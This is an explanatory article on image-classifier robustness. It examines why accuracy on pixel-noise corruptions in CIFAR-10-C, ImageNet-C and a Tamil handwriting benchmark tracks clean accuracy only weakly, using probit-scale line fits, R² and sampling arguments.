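# Why accuracy on noisy images weakly tracks accuracy on clean images

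## What does it mean for corrupted accuracy to track clean accuracy?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "frog" or "truck", to a picture. Its builders train it on a large collection of labelled pictures, then test it on a test set of pictures from the same source that were not used in training. The share of test pictures it labels correctly is its clean accuracy, also called in-distribution accuracy because the training and test pictures come from the same distribution.

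Pictures outside the test set often differ from those in it, for example because the camera is older, the light is worse, or there is mist on the lens. So researchers also measure a model's shifted accuracy, meaning its accuracy on data from another distribution. They can collect new images, which makes a natural shift, or alter the existing test images by computer, adding noise, blur, or artificial fog, which makes a synthetic corruption. Accuracy on the altered images is called corrupted accuracy.

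Corrupted accuracy tracks clean accuracy when a model's clean accuracy is enough to predict its corrupted accuracy. Two models with the same clean accuracy then have about the same corrupted accuracy, and a model with higher clean accuracy does better on corrupted images by a predictable amount. The two accuracies needn't be equal and almost never are. The relationship holds surprisingly well for many natural and synthetic shifts. Random pixel noise is the best-known exception.

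### One point per model

The standard way to check is a scatter plot. Researchers train many classifiers on one dataset, making them as different as possible in design, size, training time and so on, and test each on both clean and shifted images. Each model is one point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would sit on the diagonal, but in practice nearly all the points fall below it. Shifted accuracy tracks clean accuracy if the points fall along a narrow line rather than forming a cloud.

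Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this on a large scale. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 tests, including tests of models part-way through training. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The models included about thirty versions of convolutional networks, which are neural networks that scan a picture with small learned filters. They also included much older and cruder methods, such as comparing a picture's raw pixels with those of its nearest neighbours in the training set, or drawing a linear boundary through pixel space.

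For natural shifts, they used test sets that other teams had built as near-copies of the original. Benjamin Recht and colleagues made CIFAR-10.1 by going back to Tiny Images, the bigger collection from which CIFAR-10 came, and repeating the original selection process as closely as they could. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images. Recht and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, to make ImageNet-V2. Despite the careful copying, a standard ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, scores 8 to 9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10.

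Nothing in the older theory of distribution shift implied that such losses would be regular. The classical results are bounds of the form

|clean accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ d,

where d is some measure of the distance between the two distributions. Suppose d is 0.2. Then a model with 90% clean accuracy could score anything from 70% to 100% on the shifted data, and so could every other model with 90% clean accuracy. The bound allows a wide band around the diagonal and gives no reason for the points to gather anywhere in particular inside it. In the experiments they gathered on a line, and the line wasn't the diagonal.

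### The probit scale, the line and R²

Raw accuracy percentages are awkward to fit with a straight line because they can only run from 0 to 100%. A one-point gain halves a model's errors when accuracy is 98%, but cuts them by only 2% when accuracy is 50%. If extended far enough, a straight line through raw percentages will also go below 0% or above 100%.

The usual remedy is the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the value z for which that share of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, lies below z. If Φ(z) is the share below z, the probit is the inverse function, Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is hard to gain.

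On this scale the line for a set of models is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b.

The slope a is the gain in shifted accuracy for each unit gain in clean accuracy, both in probit units. If the slope is zero, the line is flat, and higher clean accuracy comes with no gain in shifted accuracy. The intercept b is the probit of the shifted accuracy at 50% clean accuracy, since the probit of 50% is zero.

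R² measures how closely the points fit the line. To compute it, we divide the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line by the sum of their squared vertical distances from their average height, then subtract the result from 1. This gives the share of the variation in shifted accuracy across models that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point is on the line, and an R² of 0 means the line is no better than guessing the average for every model. Values near 1 can be slightly misleading because R² uses squared distances. At an R² of 0.995, the typical miss is about 7% of the spread among models, and at 0.94 it is about 24%.

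The fit is already close without the probit transform, which improves it slightly. For both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2 (a second remake of CIFAR-10, with different people choosing the images), Miller and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 with raw percentages and 1.0 (rounded) with probits. The logit, a similar transform common in statistics, worked equally well.

These are some of their fits on the probit scale:

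| Training data | Shifted test set | What changes | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | new images, same source and procedure | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | new images, same source, other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | images come from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | images come from ImageNet, nine classes | 456 | 0.995 |
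| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | new images, same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, later years | newer satellite photographs, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | artificial fog on the same images | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | same images, brighter | 519 | 0.940 |

The values for CIFAR-10.1 (0.995) and ImageNet-V2 (0.996) are the obvious standard for judging the others. Fog comes close to them even though it is entirely artificial, so a shift doesn't have to be natural for the line to hold.

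Accuracy under a natural shift doesn't always track clean accuracy either. Camelyon17-WILDS is a set of tissue samples from breast cancer patients, and the task is to tell whether a sample contains tumour. When Miller and colleagues tested models on samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data, R² was only 0.40. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no task, to 95%. With the points spread in such a cloud, clean accuracy would be little help in choosing between those models.

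Where the line does hold, models stay close to it even when their training changes a great deal. The same team took three kinds of model (a linear classifier on raw pixels, a somewhat better classical method that uses random image features, and a ResNet) and varied their settings over huge ranges. They tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and retrained all three kinds of model on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-10.2, these changes moved models only along the line, with R² still at 0.99. A half-trained network had about the same shifted accuracy as a weaker, fully trained network with the same clean accuracy.

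### A worked prediction

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, reported the slopes and intercepts of such lines as well as their R², using neural networks from the same collection of models. For CIFAR-10.1 they found a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, which are enough to make a prediction, and an R² of 0.999.

Take a model with 95% clean accuracy. The probit of 0.95 is 1.645. Multiply by 0.842 and subtract 0.216, and the result is 1.169. The share of the bell curve below 1.169 is 0.879, so the model should get about 88% on CIFAR-10.1. The same steps for other models give:

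| Clean accuracy | Probit | 0.842 × probit − 0.216 | Predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | −0.216 | 41% |
| 70% | 0.524 | 0.226 | 59% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.863 | 81% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.169 | 88% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.743 | 96% |

The loss shrinks as clean accuracy rises, from about 11 points for the 70% model to 9 for the 90% model and 3 for the 99% model. If someone compares two models by how much accuracy each loses under a shift, the model with higher clean accuracy will usually lose less, even though it may be no more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. Between 90% and 95%, a gain of five points in clean accuracy comes with a gain of about seven on the new test set, even though the slope in probit units is below 1.

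The line for fog is nearly the same. Baek and colleagues report a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, so a model with 95% clean accuracy gets about 87% on foggy images. For artificial snow, the fit has a slope of 0.762, an intercept of −0.289 and an R² of 0.974, and the same model drops to about 83%.

Miller and colleagues conjectured that for models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, by minimising average error, the line predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within one percentage point. They proposed the same for ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images. The conjecture concerns a model's true accuracy on the new distribution, which a test set of 2,000 images can only estimate. For a model at 88%, chance in the choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

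The line describes the models that people actually train, but arithmetic doesn't force every model onto it. Miller and colleagues gave a simple way to build a model off the line, which is to take a good model and replace its answer with a random class on some share of the images. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on clean images and 88% on CIFAR-10.1, and random guesses replace half of its answers. With ten classes, random guesses are right 10% of the time, so the mixture gets 52.5% on clean images and 49% on CIFAR-10.1. The line for ordinary models predicts about 43.5% on CIFAR-10.1, so the mixture is five or six points above the line, even though it's a much worse classifier than the original model.

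The line has two uses, both of which depend on a tight fit. Someone choosing a model for conditions that differ from the test set can pick the one with the best clean accuracy, without collecting labelled data from the new conditions. The line also gives a baseline for judging claims that a model has been made more robust. The model's shifted accuracy should lie above the line, and the amount by which it does is called effective robustness.

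### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of what researchers know about corrupted accuracy comes from two benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, which serve as its test set. The corruptions fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
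- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the fifteen corruptions comes in five severities, from 1 (often hard to notice) to 5 (often ruinous), which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied a corruption from image to image, so that each image gets different fog, for example. They added one extra corruption per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers can tune a method without using the main fifteen.

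CIFAR-10-C is the small-image version of the benchmark and has all 19 corruptions, including the extra ones. The data files from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, start with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and end with the same images at severity 5. Across five severities and all the corruptions, the dataset has 950,000 images made from the same 10,000 originals. Because the photographs and labels don't change, any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption, whereas CIFAR-10.1 uses different photographs, some of which may be harder.

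The benchmarks are for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the listed corruptions, since the point was to see how models cope with distortions that are new to them. (They did allow training with other distortions, such as noise from a uniform distribution, a loophole that makes some later comparisons less clean than they look.)

They also proposed a summary score. For a model f and a corruption c, let E(f, s, c) be the model's error rate at severity s. The corruption error is

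CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)].

A model's error rate on each corruption is divided by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, so that harsh corruptions don't dominate the average. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7%. It scores 80% on Gaussian noise, where it makes about four errors for every five of AlexNet's.

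Hendrycks and Dietterich compared the clean accuracy and mCE of seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and concluded that the gains in robustness came mostly from the gains in accuracy. This roughly fits a linear trend, though seven models are very few and the order isn't perfect. ResNet-18 has a higher clean error than VGG-19 (30.2% against 27.6%) but a lower mCE (84.7% against 88.9%). Some other networks in the same paper fit the trend less well. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's (22.9% against 23.9%), but its mCE is 8.5 points lower.

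mCE is a coarse measure of tracking because it averages over fifteen corruptions, so a tight relationship on fog can hide a loose one on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered a second score, the relative mCE, which first subtracts each model's clean error and so measures only the extra errors that corruption causes. By that score the ResNet-50, at 105%, is slightly worse than AlexNet. But because the score subtracts raw error rates, models count as equally robust if they lose the same number of percentage points, and the worked example for CIFAR-10.1 shows how far ordinary models can depart from equal losses while staying on one line. The scatter plot, drawn for one corruption at a time, avoids both problems.

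### How the benchmark makes its noise

YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes a lightly adapted copy of the benchmark's released code. The code contains the recipe for each corruption, with separate constants for small and large images. Each image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Let x be one of those numbers, scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

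**Gaussian noise** adds a random amount to every number:

x′ = x + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The code draws noise independently for every pixel and colour, with equal variance everywhere, and then clips the results to the range 0 to 1. Apart from the clipping, this is white noise. Noise of this kind can appear in photographs taken in low light. At the highest ImageNet-C severity, clipping changes almost a fifth of the values in a mid-grey area.

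**Shot noise** has its origin in light itself, which arrives in separate photons. A sensor that should receive n photons on average will sometimes get a few more and sometimes a few less, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The recipe imitates this directly:

x′ = N / λ, with N drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λx.

Here λ is the average photon count at full brightness, so a smaller λ means a noisier picture. NVIDIA uses the same formula, with 1/λ in place of λ, to simulate an image sensor in its image-processing library. The noisy value x′ has mean x and variance x/λ, so the noise grows with brightness. When λ is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14 at full brightness and 0.045 at x = 0.1, and a value of 0 doesn't change. The highest ImageNet-C severity has λ = 3. After the code lowers values above 1 to 1, a colour value at this severity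 can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

**Impulse noise** leaves most of the picture alone and destroys the rest:

x′ = 0 or 1, with equal chance, for a random fraction p of the values; x′ = x for all others.

Bit errors in storage or transmission can cause salt-and-pepper noise, which is named for the black and white dots it scatters over a grey-scale picture. On colour pictures, the code picks red, green and blue values separately, so most of the dots are coloured and the fraction of pixels affected is higher than p. With p at 0.27, about 61% of pixels have at least one of their three values overwritten.

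The constants, from severity 1 to severity 5, are:

| Noise | Constant | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | σ | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot | λ | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse | p | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |

"Severity 5" noise is weaker in CIFAR-10-C than in ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian and shot noise in CIFAR-10-C would fall between severities 1 and 2 in ImageNet-C, and the strongest impulse noise between 2 and 3. But an object in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10-C image covers far fewer pixels than one in an ImageNet-C image, so a model has fewer pixels to average over and a given amount of noise may do more harm. ImageNet-C also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noise is compressed before any model receives it.

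Within one benchmark, the three noises are closer in strength than their formulas suggest. For a mid-grey value at severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 0.10 for Gaussian noise, 0.10 for shot noise and 0.13 for impulse noise. Gaussian and shot noise change nearly every value a little, while impulse noise changes a few values a lot. In all three, the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the next.

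### Fog, brightness and blur

The corruptions with tight lines work differently. For fog, the code makes a random cloud pattern by the diamond-square method, which starts from a coarse grid, sets each point in between to the average of its neighbours plus a random nudge, and repeats this on finer grids with smaller nudges. The code then adds the cloud to the picture, equally in all three colours, and scales the result down to fit the brightness range. The cloud is random, but neighbouring pixels get nearly the same amount of it. Much of the damage is loss of contrast. At severity 5, a picture that reached full brightness keeps 40% of its contrast in CIFAR-10-C and only 25% in ImageNet-C.

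The brightness corruption is deterministic. The code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, adds a constant to the value (from 0.05 to 0.3 in CIFAR-10-C, from 0.1 to 0.5 in ImageNet-C) and converts back. It clips values that exceed the maximum, so areas that were already bright lose detail.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of several. Defocus blur averages over a small disc around the pixel, as an out-of-focus lens does, and motion blur averages along a short line at a random angle. Zoom blur averages the picture with slightly enlarged copies of itself. Frosted-glass blur also swaps nearby pixels at random between two rounds of smoothing. The other three only remove fine detail, whereas pixel noise adds fine detail that wasn't in the original image.

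## How loose is the fit on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise?

For white Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.44 between clean and noisy accuracy, compared with 0.990 for fog. (Gaussian noise of similar size, but with the same covariance as the images, gave 0.93.) Clean accuracy therefore accounts for less than half of the variation among models under white noise. When the fitted line is used to predict a model's noisy accuracy, the typical error is √(1 − 0.44), or about 75%, of the spread among models, compared with 10% for fog. That is only about a quarter smaller than the error from guessing the average for every model.

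Comparable numbers for shot and impulse noise are hard to find. Miller and colleagues report theirs only on scatter plots in an appendix. The evidence that these two noises behave like Gaussian noise is less direct, and for impulse noise it is mixed.

### Loose, flat and low

A loose fit, a flat fit and low average accuracy on a corruption are different findings that are easy to confuse. The fit is loose when models with equal clean accuracy get very different corrupted accuracies. It is flat when the slope is near zero. Average accuracy is low when most models do badly on the corrupted images, whether or not they lie close to a line.

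R² mixes looseness with flatness. For the best-fitting line,

R² = a²s² / (a²s² + m²),

where a is the slope, s is the standard deviation of the models' clean accuracies in probit units, and m is the standard deviation of their misses, the vertical distances from the line. R² falls when the misses grow, but it also falls when the slope shrinks and the misses stay the same. Suppose s is 0.5 and m is 0.1. With a slope of 0.8, R² is 0.94. With a slope of 0.2 it is 0.5, and with a slope of zero it is zero, even though the line predicts corrupted accuracy equally well in all three cases.

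So an R² of 0.44 doesn't by itself show that models with equal clean accuracy differ widely on noise. We also need to know how far models fall from the fitted line, or to compare models with the same clean accuracy. Several studies include such comparisons.

A corruption can lower average accuracy without making the fit loose. If every model scored about 10% under some corruption, that corruption would be very harmful, but the next model's accuracy would be easy to predict.

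### Ranking the corruptions

Miller and colleagues ran almost 40,000 of their tests on CIFAR-10-C. They picked out eight of its 19 corruptions as having very clean linear trends, each with an R² of about 0.94 or more: fog, snow, frost, brightness, spatter, saturation, elastic distortion and defocus blur. Brightness, at 0.940, must have the lowest R² of the eight or close to it.

That leaves eleven corruptions. Miller and colleagues report that several corruptions show no linear trend and name Gaussian noise as one of the worst.

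| Corruption | R² on CIFAR-10-C | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 0.990 | Miller and colleagues |
| Snow | 0.974 | Baek and colleagues |
| Frost, spatter, saturation, elastic distortion, defocus blur | above 0.94, order unknown | Miller and colleagues |
| Brightness | 0.940 | Miller and colleagues |
| Shot, impulse and speckle noise; motion, zoom, frosted-glass and Gaussian blur; contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression | not among the eight clean fits, order unknown | Miller and colleagues |
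| White Gaussian noise | 0.44 | Miller and colleagues |

The ten corruptions in the second-to-last group may vary a good deal in how well they fit. Their absence from the list of clean fits doesn't show how loose each fit is, and some may have only just missed the list. Gaussian blur, for example, smooths an image much as defocus blur does, which is on the list, so I would be surprised if its fit were anywhere near as bad as 0.44.

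The list includes all four weather corruptions and spatter, which imitates drops on the lens, but none of the four noises. It also includes some blurs and some digital corruptions, though it omits most of them. Noise is therefore the clearest exception to the linear trend, but probably not the only one.

The fits also depend on the dataset. Miller and colleagues found that the trends for neural networks were more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. They claim this for every corruption in the main text but only for many in the appendix, so the weaker claim is safer. They left the reason open. ImageNet-C has stronger noise per pixel, so stronger noise alone can't explain the looser fit on CIFAR-10-C.

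### Different networks with equal clean accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) has the largest collection of results for ImageNet. They tested 204 models and listed each one's clean accuracy next to its average accuracy over 38 corruption settings. The settings cover the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions plus conversion to greyscale. Nearly all the corruptions appear twice, once from the stored, JPEG-compressed ImageNet-C files and once recomputed without the compression.

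Three older networks in the list have almost the same clean accuracy:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average corrupted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 35.0% |
| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 28.5% |

GoogLeNet is ten points more accurate than VGG-13 on corrupted images, but only about one point separates them on ImageNet-V2, according to figures from Taori and colleagues. The gaps are smaller among more accurate networks, but still clear. Inception-ResNet-v2 and SE-ResNeXt-101 both have a clean accuracy of about 80.2%, but Inception-ResNet-v2 averages 56.9% on the corruptions and SE-ResNeXt-101 averages 52.3%.

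These averages can't show how much of the gap comes from noise. Noise makes up eight of the 38 settings, so to produce the ten-point gap alone, it would have to separate GoogLeNet from VGG-13 by 49 points. That is hard to believe because GoogLeNet gets only 70% on clean images. Other corruptions must also contribute to the gap, which fits the long list of corruptions without a clear trend on CIFAR-10-C.

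Readers can compute the fit for a single type of noise on ImageNet-C from *imagenet testbed*, a public repository where Taori and colleagues released their results for more than 200 models in more than 200 settings. They later added low-accuracy models for the work by Miller and colleagues.

### The same network, trained again

Networks can differ on corrupted images even when their designs are identical, so the gap between GoogLeNet and VGG-13 need not be due to their different designs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.

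They also fine-tuned (further trained) BiT, a much larger network that Google had first trained on about 300 million other images. They did this on ImageNet 30 times, starting each time from the same copy of BiT, with different seeds and three ways of setting the initial values. They tested all 80 networks on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The table gives the mean accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across networks, in percentage points.

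| Test images | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |

The 50 ResNet-50s have nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but the standard deviation of their accuracies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks should be about ten points apart on pixelated images. The random choice of test images can't explain this spread, because with 50,000 images it adds only about 0.2 points of uncertainty to each network's accuracy.

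Brightness has the smallest spread in both groups, as expected from its tight fit on CIFAR-10-C. The largest spread is on pixelation for the ResNet-50s and on contrast for BiT. A low average accuracy doesn't always come with a wide spread. The ResNet-50s' average accuracy on low-contrast images is less than half their average on pixelated images, but it varies only a third as much in percentage points.

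D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification. The training procedure can return many networks that do equally well on clean data, and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that also do well on corrupted images.

They also found no clear correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy within either group, as all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. This is weaker evidence than the spread, because the clean accuracies barely differed, which left almost no variation for corrupted accuracy to correlate with. By the team's own test, the clean accuracies differed no more than random errors would make them.

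A more serious limitation here is that none of the four corruptions in the table is noise. The experiment shows that models with the same design, training data and clean accuracy can still differ in accuracy on corrupted images, but it doesn't show how much they differ on Gaussian, shot or impulse noise.

Miller and colleagues replied to this work in an appendix. They agreed that models with the same clean accuracy can differ substantially in accuracy on some ImageNet-C corruptions, and added that the same happens on CIFAR-10-C. But they saw no clear contradiction between the two sets of results, because other corruptions in both benchmarks show comparatively tight trends.

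I think they are right, based on a rough calculation. The ResNet-50s' accuracies on pixelated images have a standard deviation of about 0.09 in probit units. If a varied collection of models had accuracies on corrupted images with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the same units, and random seeds were the only source of scatter, R² would still be about 0.97. Differences that look large among copies of one network can be small compared with the range from very weak to very strong models.

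By the same calculation, random seeds alone would lower R² to 0.44 only if they mattered about four times as much for Gaussian noise as for pixelation. Differences in model design and training more likely explain much of the scatter on noise.

### A recent case: Tamil handwriting

The widest gaps on noise itself come from images of handwritten Tamil characters. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) built a corruption benchmark from 90,950 of these images, covering 156 classes and 753 writers. They fine-tuned nine ImageNet-trained networks on the characters with the same settings. The networks range from small convolutional ones (MnasNet, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet) to Swin, a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another instead of scanning it with filters. They averaged the results over five training runs, each holding out a different fifth of the images for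 testing.

All nine networks have a clean accuracy between 95.7% and 97.8%. The table's first noise column is for a single strength of Gaussian noise, σ = 0.12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which matches severity 2 in ImageNet-C. The other corruption columns are averages over five severities.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian, σ = 0.12 | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Stroke thinning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
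| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 22.9% | 97.0% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 13.4% | 96.5% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% | 59.3% | 26.8% | 7.9% | 96.5% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 97.6% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% | 96.7% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% | 25.7% | 4.6% | 9.4% | 96.0% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 10.3% | 94.9% |
| VGG-16 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 86.1% | 66.0% | 11.1% | 95.8% |
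| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.7% | 90.0% | 76.9% | 14.5% | 94.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 94.9% | 82.2% | 60.6% | 5.7% | 93.6% |
| R² with clean accuracy | | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

The last row shows the fit of a line to the nine networks' accuracies on the probit scale. For Gaussian and shot noise, clean accuracy does not predict accuracy on the noisy images. MnasNet is less than a point behind ConvNeXt on clean images. At σ = 0.12, ConvNeXt does as well as on clean images, while MnasNet falls to chance, which is 0.64% for 156 classes. MnasNet's accuracy averages 0.8% over the five severities, so it can't be much above 4% even at the mildest, σ = 0.04, which is about as weak as the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

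Stroke thinning suggests that the clean accuracies are not too close together for a line to fit. This corruption, which the team designed for handwriting, reduces each character to a skeleton one pixel wide and redraws it, with thinner strokes at higher severities. Its R² is 0.91, with the same nine networks and the same narrow range of clean accuracy. Here too, noise is not the only corruption with a poor fit, since Gaussian blur has an R² of only about 0.09 by the same calculation.

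Impulse noise differs from the other two noises in that every network does badly on it, with accuracies from 5.7% to 22.9% and an average of 12%. In probit units, the spread across networks is less than a fifth of that on Gaussian noise. The main finding is the low average. Nine networks are too few to tell whether the R² of 0.27 reflects a loose fit, a flat one or chance.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to photographs. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the particular handwriting samples, since MnasNet and ShuffleNet also had the highest corruption error when Preethi and colleagues tested on writers who had supplied no training images. But MnasNet's collapse may be specific to this task. In the ImageNet results from Taori and colleagues, the same small version of MnasNet averages 27.9% accuracy over all corruptions, close to the 28.6% of VGG-11, whose clean accuracy is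 slightly higher.

Which of these networks are most robust depends on the type of corruption. ConvNeXt and Swin have the highest accuracy of the nine on Gaussian noise but the lowest on images with reduced contrast, at 61.5% and 65.9%. EfficientNet loses a quarter of its accuracy to Gaussian noise but gets 96.8% on the reduced-contrast images.

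## How much of the looseness comes from how it is measured?

Some of the looseness might come from how it is measured. Test sets that are too small, noise too strong for any classifier to cope with, and models that are too alike can each lower R², and the last can lower it a great deal. But none of these explains why networks with nearly equal accuracy on clean images end up tens of points apart on noisy ones.

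Changing the scale of the axes wouldn't remove the scatter. Two models with the same clean accuracy but different noisy accuracy sit one above the other on the plot, and stretching the axes doesn't change that.

### Sampling error

Measured accuracy has sampling error because the test set is finite. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 30% accuracy on the 10,000 images CIFAR-10-C has at each severity, that is about 0.5 percentage points. This is far too small to explain the spread in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023), where CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of roughly 92% to 95% scored anywhere from 10% to 50% under Gaussian noise.

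Errors in the clean accuracies matter slightly more, because those accuracies are close together. If the networks are spread evenly between 92% and 95%, sampling error makes up about 8% of the variance in their clean accuracies (in probit units). Removing it would raise an R² of 0.39 to about 0.42.

The test set's size doesn't explain why accuracy on noisy images tracks clean accuracy so loosely. Accuracy on foggy images is measured on the same 10,000 photographs, and its R² with clean accuracy is 0.990.

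The fit depends on how many different photographs a test set contains, even when the total number of files stays the same. Miller and colleagues showed this with a simplified task, telling airplanes from cats. They took a limited number of images per class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. With one or two originals per class, the fit was very poor. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more originals, up to 500 per class. CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 originals per class, which is enough to avoid this problem.

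Some of the scatter may also come from chance in training. For the tumour images of Camelyon17-WILDS, Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, and R² barely changed (0.39, against 0.40 for single runs). They didn't report the same check for noisy images. It is therefore still a conjecture that random seeds explain little of the scatter on noise, although the spread among identical ResNet-50s on other corruptions also suggests this.

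### A narrow range of clean accuracy

R² also depends on how much the models differ in clean accuracy, which is s in the earlier formula R² = a²s² / (a²s² + m²). The formula holds if the misses are unrelated to clean accuracy, because the variance of corrupted accuracy is then a²s² + m², and the line accounts for only a²s².

Now keep the slope at 0.8 and the misses at 0.1, and change only the choice of models:

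| s | Clean accuracy within one standard deviation of a 90% average | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 81% to 95% | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 86% to 93% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 88% to 92% | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 89% to 91% | 0.14 |

The line predicts corrupted accuracy equally well in all four rows. R² falls because clean accuracy has less and less variation to explain, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

The narrow range of clean accuracy clearly affects the result for the networks that Kim and colleagues tested. Accuracies spread evenly from 92% to 95% have a standard deviation of about 0.07 on the probit scale. With a slope of 0.8 and typical prediction errors of 0.1 on that scale, R² would be only 0.24, even though an error of that size is just 3.5 percentage points for a model with 30% accuracy on noisy images. A low R² in such a narrow group is therefore weak evidence that clean and noisy accuracy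 are only loosely related.

The forty-point spread in accuracy on noisy images is much better evidence of a loose relationship than R² is. With a slope of 0.8, an increase in clean accuracy from 92% to 95% predicts a gain of about seven points on noisy images, from roughly 27% to 33%. The other thirty-odd points must be deviations from the trend line. A narrow range of clean accuracy can lower R² even when deviations are small, but it can't make the deviations larger.

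Two further comparisons hold the range roughly or exactly fixed. Kim and colleagues predicted networks' corrupted accuracies from their clean ones, using a line estimated from agreement between networks. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average for snow and 10.76 for Gaussian noise, though some of the second error may come from a badly estimated line, since agreement on noisy images also tracks agreement on clean images poorly. Miller and colleagues tested one collection of models on both white noise and covariance-matched noise, so the clean accuracies, and therefore s, were the same in both tests. R² was 0.44 for white noise and 0.93 for covariance-matched noise. By the formula, the misses relative to the slope were about four times as large under white noise, a difference that range restriction can't explain.

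### Floors and severities

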